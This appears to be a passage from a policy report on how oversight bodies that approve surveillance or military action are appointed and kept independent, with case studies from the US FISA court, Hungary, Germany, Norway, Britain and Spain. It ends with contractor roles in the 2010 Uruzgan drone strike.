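Yoon and Bolsonaro had chosen the officers whose help they later asked for. A government could avoid this by letting someone outside the executive choose the approvers, as the United States does for some spying. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rules on government requests to tap phones and search homes in investigations of foreign spies and terrorists. The Chief Justice of the Supreme Court alone picks all its judges.

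The court approves surveillance, not the use of force, but it is a useful comparison because one person appoints all its judges, and they approve secret operations after hearing only the government's side.

### How the court works

Congress created the court in 1978, after a Senate investigation exposed decades of political spying by the intelligence agencies. It began with seven judges and has had 11 since 2001. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court and Court of Review, 1978-present*, the judges serve staggered terms of up to seven years and cannot serve again. They must come from at least seven judicial circuits, and at least three must live within 20 miles of Washington.

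All of them are already federal district judges, nominated by a president and confirmed by the Senate. They keep their ordinary courtrooms and life tenure while they serve, so the president cannot dismiss them, and the chief justice cannot reward them with a second term.

An ordinary request goes through four steps:

1. FBI agents draft an application, Justice Department lawyers check it, a senior national security official certifies its purpose, and the attorney general or a top deputy approves it.
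2. The government sends the court a proposed version at least seven days before it wants a ruling. The court's own staff lawyers look for weaknesses and ask questions.
3. The judges take turns sitting in Washington for a week. The judge on duty indicates whether the request looks acceptable, needs changes or needs a hearing. The government can then revise it, drop it or insist on a ruling.
4. The judge rules on the final version, chiefly on whether there is probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

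Nobody represents the target, who usually never learns of the request. A judge who refuses must give written reasons, and the government can appeal to a review court of three judges, whom the chief justice also picks. In an emergency, the attorney general can start the surveillance first and apply for approval within seven days.

Eleven judges on a weekly rota could easily become a system of alternative approval, in which the government waits for a friendlier judge. The law guards against this by barring any single judge from rehearing an application that another has denied, according to PolicyRisk's *Designation of judges*. The rule might not cover an application that the government withdraws after an unfavourable first response, but the government must list its earlier applications about the same person.

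In 2015 Congress added outside advisers to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The court keeps a list of at least five lawyers and other experts, and must appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless the judge decides that an adviser isn't appropriate. The advisers argue about the law and privacy but do not represent the target.

### How often it refuses

From 1979 to 2012 the government filed nearly 34,000 applications and the court refused 11, all after 2002. Critics called the court a rubber stamp when Edward Snowden's leaks drew attention to it in 2013.

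Reggie Walton, then the presiding judge, replied that these figures left out everything that happened before the final filing. He had his staff track changes to matters from July to September 2013. In 24.4% of matters, the court's questions or actions had led to substantive changes in either the information the government supplied or the surveillance the court allowed.

Since 2015, the law has required court administrators to publish a count of how the court ruled on applications as first proposed. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) gives both counts for 2025. The government filed 254 final applications for electronic surveillance or physical searches. Of these, 250 included electronic surveillance, and the court approved some collection in every one. The administrators counted 257 proposed applications, of which the court granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied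 three in full. The approval rate for 2025 can therefore be 100% when based on final applications, even though the court changed or refused 39% of the proposed ones.

The second count is more informative, but it mixes large changes with small ones. A judge may add one to the total either by shortening an order by a month or by protecting a lawyer's calls with clients.

### Why a high approval rate says little

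Suppose FBI agents want to wiretap 1,000 people, and a strict court would refuse 300 of the requests. Government lawyers know roughly where the court draws the line, so they drop 290 of those 300 and file the other 710. The court refuses ten, an approval rate of 98.6%. Now suppose a lax court would refuse only ten of the 1,000. The lawyers file them all, and the approval rate is 99%. The two rates are almost the same, but the strict court prevents 290 more wiretaps.

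Knowing how many applications lawyers abandon before filing would help tell the two courts apart, but the government doesn't publish that number. The accuracy of what the judges read is easier to check, and audits have found problems with it.

In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general examined the surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. He found 17 significant errors or omissions across the four successive applications, including evidence in Page's favour that the FBI had left out. A different judge had approved each application. The department later conceded that the last two orders had lacked a sufficient basis.

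The inspector general then sampled 29 other applications. Four had no supporting file, and the other 25 each contained apparent errors or unsupported facts, about 20 on average. The department concluded that very few of these were material. Even so, the Page case shows that four judges add little protection when they all read the same misleading file. Walton had admitted in 2013 that the court could not investigate whether the government was telling it the truth.

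### Whom the chief justices chose

Republican presidents appointed all three chief justices since 1978. In 2007 Theodore Ruger, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, studied the judges William Rehnquist chose, and in July 2013 *The New York Times* analysed every judge who had served. The newspaper found that 66% of the judges chosen by Warren Burger and Rehnquist were Republican appointees, and 39% had once worked for the executive branch. Among the judges chosen by John Roberts, who took over in 2005, the figures were 86% and 50%. Ten of the 11 judges serving at the time of the analysis were Republican appointees.

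Chance is a poor explanation for that. If Roberts had drawn 11 names from a bench divided evenly between the parties, he would have got ten or more Republican appointees about 0.6% of the time. But he may have wanted judges with long experience or a national security background, and either preference could tilt the list without any wish to help the government. The balance later changed. James Boasberg and Rudolph Contreras, who led the court in turn from 2020 to 2023, were both Obama appointees.

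No published study appears to link a judge's background to rulings on this court. Such a study would be difficult because most orders are secret and nearly all approve something. A few known cases suggest that party is a weak guide to how a judge will rule. For example, the four judges who let the FBI wiretap a former Trump adviser were all Republican appointees.

Judges also divided over phone records, though not along the expected party lines. From 2006 the surveillance court let the National Security Agency (NSA) collect records of nearly all Americans' calls, and more than a dozen of its judges renewed the permission. When opponents were able to sue in ordinary courts in 2013, a judge appointed by George W. Bush found the programme probably unconstitutional, and a Clinton appointee upheld it. In 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled unanimously that the law had never authorised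 it.

That last ruling is better evidence about procedure than about appointments. For seven years the surveillance judges had heard only the government's lawyers on a doubtful reading of the law, and none is known to have rejected it. The appeals court heard both sides. James Robertson, a former surveillance court judge, said in 2013 that judges need to hear both sides of a case.

### When the court ruled against the government

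The court has sometimes objected strongly, usually by changing how surveillance worked and not by ending it.

- **2002:** The full court complained of errors in some 75 applications and limited how far prosecutors could steer intelligence surveillance. The review court, meeting for the first time in its history, reversed the limits.
- **2009:** Walton learned that the NSA had been checking new phone records against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met the legal standard. For about six months he made the agency seek the court's approval for each search of the database, except in emergencies.
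- **2011:** Judge John Bates found that part of the NSA's internet collection violated the Constitution because it swept in tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year. The agency changed its procedures, and he approved them the next month.
- **2018:** Boasberg ruled that the FBI's rules for searching foreign intelligence data for Americans' messages fell short of the law and the Constitution. Outside advisers had argued against the rules, and the review court upheld much of his decision.

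In 2009 Walton replaced a blanket approval with separate ones after he discovered abuse. He could do so because the programme needed a new order every 90 days.

After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush had avoided the risk of refusal by authorising the NSA to intercept some Americans' international calls without going to the court. Of its judges, only the presiding judge knew. When *The New York Times* revealed the programme in December 2005, Robertson resigned from the court. Who had appointed the judges made no difference, because the equipment didn't require their consent and the telephone companies cooperated without it. A strike approver could be bypassed in the same way if the weapons worked without her approval.

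### Section 702: one order for hundreds of thousands of targets

The court's most important approval today is its yearly review of the categories and rules for surveillance under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which doesn't cover individual targets. Section 702 lets the agencies collect messages from foreigners abroad with the help of American companies. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that the agencies target hundreds of thousands of people a year, and that the government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the results. The agencies also collect messages that Americans write to those foreigners.

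On March 17, 2026, the court objected to search filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the legally required approvals and records, but it still approved another year of collection. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that the ruling should have become public, at least in summary, by September 13. It was still secret in late October, when two Democratic senators demanded its release. The Justice Department was reportedly appealing.

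This is a very large blanket approval. A refusal could have cut off much of the president's intelligence, so it was much easier to order repairs while collection continued.

Critics also doubt the FBI's compliance record. Its director, Kash Patel, has claimed more than 99% compliance in searches for Americans' data. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* argues that analysts did not log the filtered searches as searches, so audits could miss them. If so, the compliance rate has the same flaw as the approval rate, because it covers only what reaches the checkers.

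Section 702 lapsed on June 12, the day after the House rejected a short extension by 198 votes to 218. Collection continues because the March order is valid for a year. The House had passed a longer renewal in April, but the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking it up. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reported in November that Senator Mark Warner saw attaching the renewal to a larger bill as the only way to pass it in 2026. The court and its rules for ordinary applications continue without Section 702, but the judges could not approve another year of the programme after March 17, 2027 without a renewal.

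### Proposals to spread the appointing power

Four proposals from 2013 would have ended the chief justice's monopoly:

- Members of Congress would choose judges, under a House bill called the FISA Court Accountability Act.
- The chief judges of the circuits would put forward names, and the chief justice would choose from them, under a bill by Senator Richard Blumenthal.
- The president would nominate the judges and the Senate would confirm them, under a bill by Representative Adam Schiff.
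- The nine Supreme Court justices would divide the appointments among themselves, an idea from a review group that President Obama had set up after the Snowden leaks.

Letting members of Congress pick the judges raises a constitutional difficulty. The Congressional Research Service's *Reform of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)* (2014) explains that Congress has long let sitting judges serve temporarily on another court by *designation*, without a new appointment. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that members of Congress cannot appoint federal officers, and a court might treat picking judges for designation as appointing them.

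Schiff's bill had a different weakness. Senate confirmation would have let the public look at the candidates, but the president, whose agencies file the applications, would have gained a say over who hears them. Presidents already nominate district judges, but without knowing which of them will later sit on this court.

Bates, by then the administrator of the federal courts, defended the existing system in a letter to Congress in January 2014. He thought the chief justice was uniquely placed to identify suitable judges, and he opposed a permanent privacy advocate, warning that one could slow the court without helping it much. His first argument is partly persuasive, since a chief justice knows many district judges and has no surveillance programme to protect, but it depends on trusting whoever holds the office. Congress kept the selection rule and added the advisers in 2015.

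### Hungary: the minister signs

In Hungary, a judge decides whether the police can tap a phone in a criminal investigation. The justice minister decides when the intelligence services want a tap for national security before any investigation has begun. The prime minister chooses the justice minister and can replace the ministers who run the intelligence services.

Two Hungarian lawyers challenged their country's system of having a minister approve surveillance by the anti-terrorism police. In *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for them unanimously. It found that the law let the police watch practically anyone and did not require proof that the surveillance was strictly necessary. It held that a minister, as a political figure, cannot independently assess that necessity, and it preferred control by judges.

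The government argued that a minister, unlike a judge, knows the threats and answers to parliament. But parliament can hold a minister to account only for what it finds out, and these files are secret.

The rule stayed in force after the judgment. In 2021 journalists revealed that someone had infected the phones of Hungarian reporters and others with Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. A politician from the ruling party later admitted that the interior ministry had bought it. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority said it had found nothing unlawful in these cases, because the services had obtained the necessary permissions. This shows that a permission proves little when a member of the government grants it.

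The civil liberties group TASZ sued to obtain the ministry's figures. Hüttl (2026) writes in *A jogállam egy Tisza-kormány alatt is ott kezdődik* that the services made 6,129 new requests from January 2017 to July 2021. He considers the minister's control both a formality and unlawful, but he worked on the lawsuits and so is not neutral. The figures do not show which approvals involved Pegasus.

Fuller numbers came out after Viktor Orbán lost the April 2026 election. 24.hu obtained ministry data showing 18,906 approvals and 50 refusals in his 16 years in office (*19 ezer titkos megfigyelést engedélyeztek Orbán igazságügyi miniszterei*, 2026). The refusals listed by service add up to 46, and nobody has publicly explained the other four. The table compares these figures with the American ones.

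| Approver | Period | Requests | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| US court, final applications | 1979–2012 | nearly 34,000 | 11 (0.03%) |
| US court, proposed applications | 2025 | 257 | 3 in full (1.2%), 15 in part |
| Hungarian justice ministers | 2010–2026 | 18,956 | 50 (0.26%) |

By the old American measure, Orbán's ministers refused about eight times as often as the court did. Few people would call them the stricter approvers, which is a good reason not to judge an approval loop by its refusal rate.

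Workload is more revealing. Approvals averaged 755 a year from 2002 to 2010 and 1,181 under Orbán, according to 444's *Orbánék még a szocialistáknál is paranoiásabbak voltak* (2026). They peaked at 1,469 in 2021. In *Törvényesen füleltek-e az Orbán-rendszer titkosszolgálatai?* (2026), Telkes calculates that the minister would have had to study five or six thick files every working day. A deputy could also sign, and Telkes thinks this is probably how Pál Völner, a state secretary, approved wiretaps while investigators were tapping his own phone with a judge's permission.

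On December 4, 2026, the new prime minister, Péter Magyar, announced that an internal review had found political spying under Orbán. According to Reuters' *Hungarian PM says former PM Orban used intelligence agencies for political goals*, he described unjustified surveillance of critics, his party and his family. Outsiders cannot yet test the claim because the review is still secret, and Magyar is both an alleged target and Orbán's main rival. It is also unclear how many of those operations went to the minister for approval, and a stricter approver would not have stopped any that bypassed him.

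Magyar's government now holds the same power. In October 2026, ten years after the Strasbourg ruling, Magyar Nemzet's *Mikor hallgathatják le a telefonját?* still described the minister as approving these wiretaps.

### One appointer or nine?

The American chief justice and the Hungarian prime minister are both single appointers, but only the prime minister runs the agencies that seek approval. A Hungarian justice minister who refuses too many wiretaps may lose his job, while an American judge who refuses one still has a job for life. Adding appointers would not have fixed the Hungarian system if they had been other ministers in the same cabinet.

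Once the appointers are independent, their number starts to matter, mostly as insurance against loyalists filling the whole court. Suppose each appointer has a 10% chance of coming under the government's control, independently of the others, and then picks only loyalists. With one appointer, the chance that loyalists eventually fill the whole court is 10%. With nine appointers sharing the seats equally, that chance falls to one in a billion, but the chance that loyalists fill at least some of the seats is 61% (1 − 0.9⁹). On average, loyalists fill a tenth of the seats in both cases.

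Whether nine appointers are safer than one depends on how the court uses its judges. If several judges must agree, nine appointers are much safer, because one honest judge can block a request. If one judge decides each case and the government can steer its requests, nine appointers may be worse, because the government needs to find only one loyalist. The American court assigns one judge to each case, so dividing the appointments would help most if combined with stricter control over which judge gets a request.

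The staggered terms already slow down a bad chief justice. With 11 seats and seven-year terms, he fills about three seats every two years and needs roughly four years to choose a majority. But Roberts has been chief justice for 21 years and has now chosen every member.

Secret approvals for strikes would strain this model further. In 2013 some senators suggested a similar court for drone strikes, and Robertson objected that judges should not decide whom to kill before there is a real case. A mistaken wiretap order can end the next week, and a judge can order the government to destroy the recordings, but an approver who hears only the government's side before a strike cannot correct a mistake afterward.

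## Do opposition nominees and supermajority votes keep an approval body independent?

Parliaments have two common ways to stop a government from filling an approval body with its own people. A *reserved seat* can be filled only by a rival party, which gives that party a member who sees the files and can object. A *supermajority* rule sets the threshold for electing members above half, such as at three fifths or two thirds. A government with 55% of the seats then needs votes from other parties, so it has to propose someone they can accept.

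A reserved seat tends to bring in partisans from each side, while a supermajority should bring in people whom neither side minds much.

The value of a reserved seat depends on how the body decides. Suppose a government fills five of seven approver posts with loyalists and the opposition names the other two, who each refuse an unlawful strike with probability 0.2. If all seven must agree, at least one of the two blocks the strike 36% of the time. If a majority decides, the five loyalists outvote them every time. Opposition nominees may be more likely to refuse. If each did so with probability 0.6, they would block 84% of unlawful strikes under unanimity, though they might also refuse more lawful ones.

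### Who chooses the overseers

Germany, Norway and Britain have well-developed bodies for checking secret surveillance. The table compares them with a court in Hungary and a judicial council in Spain, where supermajority rules have had harder tests.

| Body | Who proposes members | Who chooses them | Threshold | Term | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Control Council, Germany | Heads of two federal courts and the chief federal prosecutor | Parliamentary oversight panel | Majority | 12 years, once | Approves beforehand, can block |
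| Parliamentary oversight panel, Germany | Party groups | Bundestag (lower house) | Majority of all members | One parliament | Reviews, cannot block |
| EOS Committee, Norway | Parliament's presidium | Parliament | Majority | Up to 4 years, renewable once | Reviews, cannot block |
| Judicial Commissioners, Britain | Senior judges and the justice minister | Prime minister | No vote | 3 years, renewable | Approve beforehand, can block |
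| Constitutional Court, Hungary | Party groups, through a committee | Parliament | Two thirds | 9 years (12 until 2026) | Strikes down laws |
| General Council of the Judiciary, Spain | Mostly party leaders, in practice | Both houses of parliament | Three fifths | 5 years | Appoints senior judges |

None of the four surveillance bodies requires a supermajority. Politicians from rival parties sit on the two that only review, while judges and prosecutors staff the two that can block an operation. Governments have a fair reason for this, since a party politician could misuse a veto over a wiretap, but it means that opposition members usually become involved only after the decision.

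### The seats the German majority left empty

Germany's Independent Control Council began work in 2022, after the Constitutional Court found that no independent body was checking the foreign intelligence service's surveillance. Its six members rule on whether planned surveillance is lawful before the service carries it out. The opposition has no seats on the council, but it can influence the choice of members through the oversight panel that elects them.

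The Bundestag elects that panel from its own members. The Bundestag's *Wahl der Mitglieder des Parlamentarischen Kontrollgremiums gemäß Artikel 45d des Grundgesetzes* (2025) lists the nine people the party groups nominated in June 2025. The governing parties nominated five, three from the Christian Democrats and two from the Social Democrats. The far-right AfD, the largest opposition party, nominated two, and the Greens and the Left nominated one each. Each candidate needed 316 of the 630 votes. Das Parlament reported that six won and that the AfD and Left candidates fell short.

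The governing parties would have held five of nine seats but ended up with five of six. Panel members are sworn to secrecy and may publicly assess a matter only if two thirds of those present agree. The coalition's five members would have needed an opposition vote to reach that threshold on a panel of nine, but on a panel of six they can reach it alone. The single Green member cannot give a public assessment without their support. The two parties left out hold about a third of the Bundestag's seats.

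The majority had a serious reason to keep the AfD out. In May 2025 the domestic intelligence service had classified the party as right-wing extremist, a label the party challenged in court. The panel supervises that service, so AfD members might have read files on their own colleagues. But a government spying on its opponents for bad reasons could use the same argument. The case against the Left's candidate was weaker and seems to have rested mainly on the Christian Democrats' refusal to work with her party. The AfD nominated the same two men again in May 2026, according to the Bundestag's *Wahl von Mitgliedern des Parlamentarischen Kontrollgremiums gemäß Artikel 45d des Grundgesetzes* (2026).

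The panel probably cannot correct the judges it elects. A 2021 Bundestag research paper reports two experts' view that the Constitutional Court's ruling bars the panel from reviewing the Council's individual cases. When an interviewer in Humanistische Union's *Wie steht es um die parlamentarische Kontrolle von Nachrichtendiensten* asked Konstantin von Notz, the panel's Green member, about dissatisfaction and frequent staff changes at the Council, he declined to discuss personnel in public.

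### Norway's former politicians

Norway's EOS Committee oversees the country's intelligence, surveillance and security services. Five of its seven members have political backgrounds in different parties, and the other two bring legal and technical expertise, according to the EOS Committee's *Annual report for 2025* (2026). Sitting members of parliament and former employees of the services cannot join. The mix of parties comes from parliament's stated wish for a varied committee, and no seat is reserved for a particular party.

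The members can search the services' computer systems without telling the services what they are looking for. They cannot give the services orders, and the services decide what in a report is classified. The foreign intelligence service can also withhold "particularly sensitive" information, such as the identities of its human sources.

A recent Norwegian case shows what review without a veto can achieve. Once a court has approved copying traffic from cables that cross the border, the law lets the foreign intelligence service store metadata, such as who emailed whom and when. The service may store the content of messages only for targets that a court has approved. In December 2024 the committee asked how the service kept metadata separate from content. The next month, the service found that its software was storing email subject lines, which count as content, and switched off one module.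 In April it found two more modules doing this, but it did not completely stop storing subject lines until about the start of September.

The EOS Committee's *Special Report on unlawful data storage* (2025) criticised the service for breaking the law and acting too slowly. The head of the service accepted much of this, but replied that his own staff had identified the problem and that nobody had analysed the subject lines. The service deleted the subject lines without first counting them, so outsiders cannot check how many it held.

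A committee with a veto could have ended the storage in January. But prior approval had not prevented the breach, because the courts authorised metadata and the purchased software stored other data. A commander who approves a class of targets similarly depends on the software to stay within what was approved.

Norway also gives the targets of secret police surveillance a lawyer, though the lawyer is not allowed to contact them. The committee studied rulings on the domestic security service's requests and found that the lawyers had no objection in 84% of cases, objected in part in 10% and opposed the whole request in 6%. Every appeal they brought failed. The requests may have been sound, or the lawyers may have known too little to object because they could not talk to the people they represented.

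Members of the committee can also leave for better posts. In February 2025 the chair, Astri Aas-Hansen, became justice minister, which put her in charge of the security service she had been overseeing. Hege Solbakken left at the end of September 2026 to become a county governor, a post the government fills. Nothing suggests that either went easy on the services. Still, membership is about a fifth of a full-time job, and a member who might want a government post has some reason not to antagonize the government.

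### Britain's double lock

Britain uses neither opposition nominees nor supermajority votes. A minister authorises an intrusive warrant, and a Judicial Commissioner, a serving or retired senior judge, must then approve it. Officials call this the *double lock*. In urgent cases the commissioner can approve the warrant afterwards, within three working days. The prime minister appoints the commissioners on the joint recommendation of the justice minister and the heads of the judiciary. Removing one takes a vote of both houses of parliament, except in cases such as bankruptcy or imprisonment.

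The prime minister can therefore dismiss the minister but not the judge, so the two approvers answer to different people once in office. But commissioners' terms are renewable, which weakens this separation. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO, 2025) announced that three of them had received another three years. A commissioner who wants to stay has a reason to keep the government content, although most are near the end of long careers and don't need the job.

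Commissioners refused 13 applications in 2024 and asked for more information in 93 other cases, according to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). Nine of the refusals were among 6,095 requests to intercept communications or hack devices, a refusal rate of about 0.15%. Some of those requests came from police chiefs, not ministers. An applicant can ask the chief commissioner to reconsider another commissioner's refusal.

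A refusal rate is a poor measure of how strict an approver is, as the record of Hungary's justice ministers showed. The commissioners' dependence on ministers for money and documents is more worrying. The home secretary, who signs many of the warrants, set the office's budget for 2025/26 at £15.31 million, about 4% less than the year before. Requests for communications data, which the office also handles, had risen by 31.5% in four years. In 2023 the foreign secretary refused to give the chief commissioner some documents, the first time any public authority had done so. The government released them in September 2024 after the commissioner challenged the decision.

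### When a whole parliament is the approver

Germany gives the opposition the largest formal role in decisions on force. In 1994 the Constitutional Court ruled that the government needs the Bundestag's consent before it sends armed troops abroad. Under a 2005 law, members can approve or reject a request but not change it, and they can withdraw their consent later.

Every opposition member of the Bundestag has a vote, but approval takes only an ordinary majority, which a German government usually has. No deployment request is known to have failed. The closest vote came in November 2001, when Chancellor Gerhard Schröder combined a vote of confidence with the vote on sending troops to the campaign that followed the September 11 attacks. Coalition members who opposed the mission risked bringing down their own government if they voted no. Schröder won with 336 votes, two more than he needed.

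The rule still has some effect, because a government that expects a public vote asks for something it can defend. Mandates set a maximum number of troops and an end date, usually within a year. But each mandate is a blanket approval, and the Bundestag does not vote on individual strikes.

The opposition can do more in court than by voting, since any parliamentary group can sue. The liberal FDP, then in opposition, sued over German crews on NATO radar aircraft that patrolled over Turkey during the 2003 Iraq war. In 2008 the Constitutional Court held that the government should have asked parliament for consent. The Greens sued over the 2011 military evacuation from Libya and lost in 2015, when the court accepted that the government need not seek a vote on an urgent operation that had ended before parliament could influence it.

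An automated strike might be over within minutes. The 2005 law also defines a deployment as the involvement of German soldiers in armed operations, so lawyers would probably argue over whether it covers drones that operators control from a base in Germany.

### Hungary: two thirds in one party's hands

Hungary once chose constitutional judges through a nominating committee with one member from each party in parliament, whatever its size, and a nominee then needed a two-thirds vote of parliament. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's Fidesz and its ally won 263 of 386 seats, just over two thirds, with about 53% of the party-list vote. That summer they amended the constitution so that parties sat on the committee in proportion to their seats. They also enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15 and lengthened terms from nine years to 12. Within a few years, judges whom Fidesz had chosen without the opposition's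 agreement held most of the seats on the court.

The two-thirds rule had not changed, but Fidesz could now meet it without opposition votes. A party can win two thirds of the seats with less than two thirds of the vote. In 2014 Fidesz won about 45% of the list vote and 133 of the 199 seats, the minimum for a two-thirds majority.

The rule did have an effect after Fidesz lost its two-thirds majority in by-elections in 2015. Several seats on the court then stayed empty for months. In November 2016 Fidesz made a deal with LMP, a small green party, and the two elected four judges together. Judges Fidesz had chosen earlier still dominated the court, so LMP gained little influence over its rulings.

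In April 2026 Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, won a two-thirds majority, and in July it amended the constitution by 139 votes to six while Fidesz boycotted the vote. The amendment ended constitutional judges' terms at age 70, which removed four judges, including the court's president, Péter Polt, an ally of Orbán, as Zaikova reports in *The Hungarian Parliament has removed the president*. The amendment also removed Hungary's head of state, Tamás Sulyok. In June, Sulyok had asked the Constitutional Court to assess laws aimed at a single person, but the court could not hear the request because seven judges recused themselves over their own stake in the matter, according to UNIAN's *В Венгрии парламент проголосовал за отстранение президента, назначенного Орбаном*.

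In September parliament filled the seats with five Tisza nominees, elected by 137 votes to six, ma.hu's *Megválasztották az Alkotmánybíróság új tagjait* (2026) reports. The nationalist party Mi Hazánk had also named five candidates, but a parliamentary committee declined to support them. Fidesz walked out before the vote. Counting a judge elected in July, Tisza had filled six of the court's 15 seats. In November parliament elected that judge, Pál Sonnevend, president of the court, according to Teraz.sk's *Maďarský parlament zvolil za predsedu Ústavného súdu Pála Sonnevenda* (2026).

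The new judges include professors, senior judges and the legal director of Transparency International's Hungarian branch. One of them, Nóra Chronowski, told the committee that she would see striking down a law as proof that the constitutional change had worked. The new judges may well be more independent than their predecessors. But Amnesty International complained that one party was again choosing judges without consulting anyone, as under Orbán, according to ČT24's *Maďarský parlament schválil nového ústavního soudce. Jako za Orbána, zní kritika*.

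Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) accepts that the government has a mandate to undo Fidesz's stacking of institutions, but criticises it for allowing only five days of consultation and bypassing the impeachment procedure. It compares the new age limit with the one Fidesz set in 2011, which forced out senior judges at 62 until the EU's highest court found it unlawful. Fidesz later lifted the age limit for constitutional judges so that five it favoured could stay. Jaraczewski (2026), in *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, calls the dismissals perilous but necessary.

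If Magyar had let the judges chosen by one party finish their terms, they could have blocked his reforms for years. But by ending those terms early, he has given any later government with a two-thirds majority a precedent for doing the same to his judges.

### Spain: five and a half years without a deal

Spain's General Council of the Judiciary appoints the country's senior judges. Each house of parliament elects ten of the council's 20 ordinary members by a three-fifths vote. The council that took office in 2013, when the conservative People's Party (PP) had an absolute majority, reached the end of its term in December 2018. By then the Socialists governed and the PP had enough seats to block replacements. The old council stayed in office until July 2024.

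The PP argued that judges should elect the council's judicial members themselves, as European bodies recommend. But it also had an interest in delay, because the old council kept a conservative majority and went on appointing judges. In 2021 the government's majority took away the outgoing council's power to make most senior appointments, partly to force a deal. The PP still refused, and by 2024 about a third of the Supreme Court's posts were empty.

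A 2018 deal collapsed after newspapers published a message in which the PP's leader in the Senate told colleagues that the deal would let the party control the Supreme Court's criminal chamber "from behind". The two parties finally agreed in June 2024, with the European Commission mediating, and each filled ten seats.

When parties trade seats in this way, each votes for the other's names in return for votes for its own, which satisfies the three-fifths rule without producing a candidate both sides trust. Even so, the result was better than one party filling all 20 seats. The new members split ten to ten over their president for weeks, then agreed on Isabel Perelló, a Supreme Court judge who had not been either camp's first choice.

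### Ways out of a deadlock, and who gains from them

A supermajority rule for appointments needs a way to break deadlock when the body has to keep working and one side gains from an empty seat. For strike approvers, which side gains depends on whether strikes can go ahead while a post is vacant. If they can't, an opposition could block all strikes by rejecting every candidate. If they can, a government that dislikes oversight has a strong incentive to prevent an appointment.

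Each of the usual solutions can be abused:

- The old members stay until successors arrive. The party that prefers them then stalls, as the PP did.
- The threshold drops after failed votes. A government with an ordinary majority can propose unacceptable people and wait. In 2020 Spain's governing parties introduced a bill to let an absolute majority elect the council's judicial members, and dropped it the next year after European criticism.
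- Another body makes the choice. Since a constitutional amendment of December 2024, either chamber of Germany's parliament can fill a seat on the Constitutional Court that the other has left vacant for too long. A party that is stronger in the second chamber gains by blocking the first.
- Someone appoints a temporary member. Whoever makes that appointment may never get round to a permanent one, and the temporary member has the same reason to be compliant as China's acting commanders.
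- A lottery picks from names that both sides put forward. Each side may then nominate its most loyal candidate, since it has an even chance of winning the seat outright.

The safest way to break a deadlock over nominees probably leaves both parties worse off than a compromise would. Letting senior judges make the choice might do that, as long as neither party controls them and the parties have not already packed the courts. A majority can also remove the supermajority requirement. The US Senate once needed 60 votes to end debate on a judicial nominee. Democrats cut that to a simple majority for most nominees in 2013, and Republicans did the same for the Supreme Court in 2017.

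### Applying the rules to strike approvers

Forethought's proposal that several officials should approve orders to a large automated force could use opposition nominees or supermajority votes. The main requirements in the US Senate's draft defence bill include neither. The rest of this section is therefore inferred from surveillance bodies and courts.

A reserved seat would help most if a strike required the opposition nominee's consent and the government could not remove her. The US privacy board limits how many seats each party can hold, but President Trump still dismissed its Democrats. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress would probably struggle to protect an American strike approver any better. Germany or Norway might find it easier, since their parliaments already choose overseers whom ministers cannot dismiss.

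A party nominee with a veto could also hold up a lawful war to embarrass the government. As a compromise, her refusal could stop a strike for a fixed time and send the case to a judge whom neither party had chosen alone. That would suit a planned campaign or an operation inside the country, where a delay of hours rarely matters, but not defence against incoming missiles.

Supermajority elections also take time. Parliament could not realistically hold a separate election for each of the 35 people needed to staff seven posts day and night. It could elect a smaller group that approves campaigns and chooses the duty officers, but the officers would then answer to that group. Party leaders could also trade seats in the group, as they did in Spain.

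## What changes when the people in the loop work for a contractor?

Companies, not the government, hire many of the people who prepare a strike, and this hiring is less public than elections to an oversight body. American rules bar these employees from ordering an attack but let them do much of the work a commander relies on to know what he is about to hit.

### What only the government may do

A 1998 US statute defines an *inherently governmental function* as one "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. In 2011 the White House's procurement office issued a policy letter with examples, including combat, the command of military forces and the direction of intelligence operations. For other work, the letter's test is how much discretion the job involves. A contractor may draft options or carry out a decision if an official sets the overall course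 and can override the contractor.

A 2010 Defense Department instruction reserves decisions about deadly force in combat for the government. Contractors may still advise on how to operate a weapon and give other support that leaves them no discretion. These rules partly fill a gap in Directive 3000.09, which does not say who may approve a strike. The table applies the rules to the strike on a suspected missile launcher.

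| Task | Who may do it |
|---|---|
| Watch drone video and describe it | Soldiers or contractors |
| Write, maintain and configure targeting software | Mostly contractors |
| Declare the target hostile | Government personnel |
| Authorise the strike | Government personnel |
| Fire the weapon | Government personnel |

The rules protect the decision itself. They do much less to protect the information behind it.

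### Uruzgan, February 21, 2010

Before dawn on February 21, 2010, a US special forces team was searching a village in Uruzgan province, in southern Afghanistan. A drone crew at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada spent more than three hours following three vehicles in the area that were carrying about 30 people.

A team of analysts called screeners watched the same video at Hurlburt Field in Florida and typed what they saw into a chat room. The primary screener, who relayed the team's observations to the crew, was a civilian working for the contractor SAIC. The screeners could not speak directly to the captain on the ground who would decide on the strike. An observation from Florida had to pass through four handovers:

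1. The screener typed it to the crew's intelligence coordinator in Nevada.
2. The coordinator told the pilot.
3. The pilot radioed the air controller with the special forces team.
4. The controller told the captain.

The screeners reported at least one child near a vehicle. In the cockpit transcript, the sensor operator did not think children would be out at that hour, and the pilot complained that the screeners were quicker to call out children than rifles. The ground force heard mainly about adolescents, and the controller answered that a boy of 12 or 13 with a weapon was just as dangerous.

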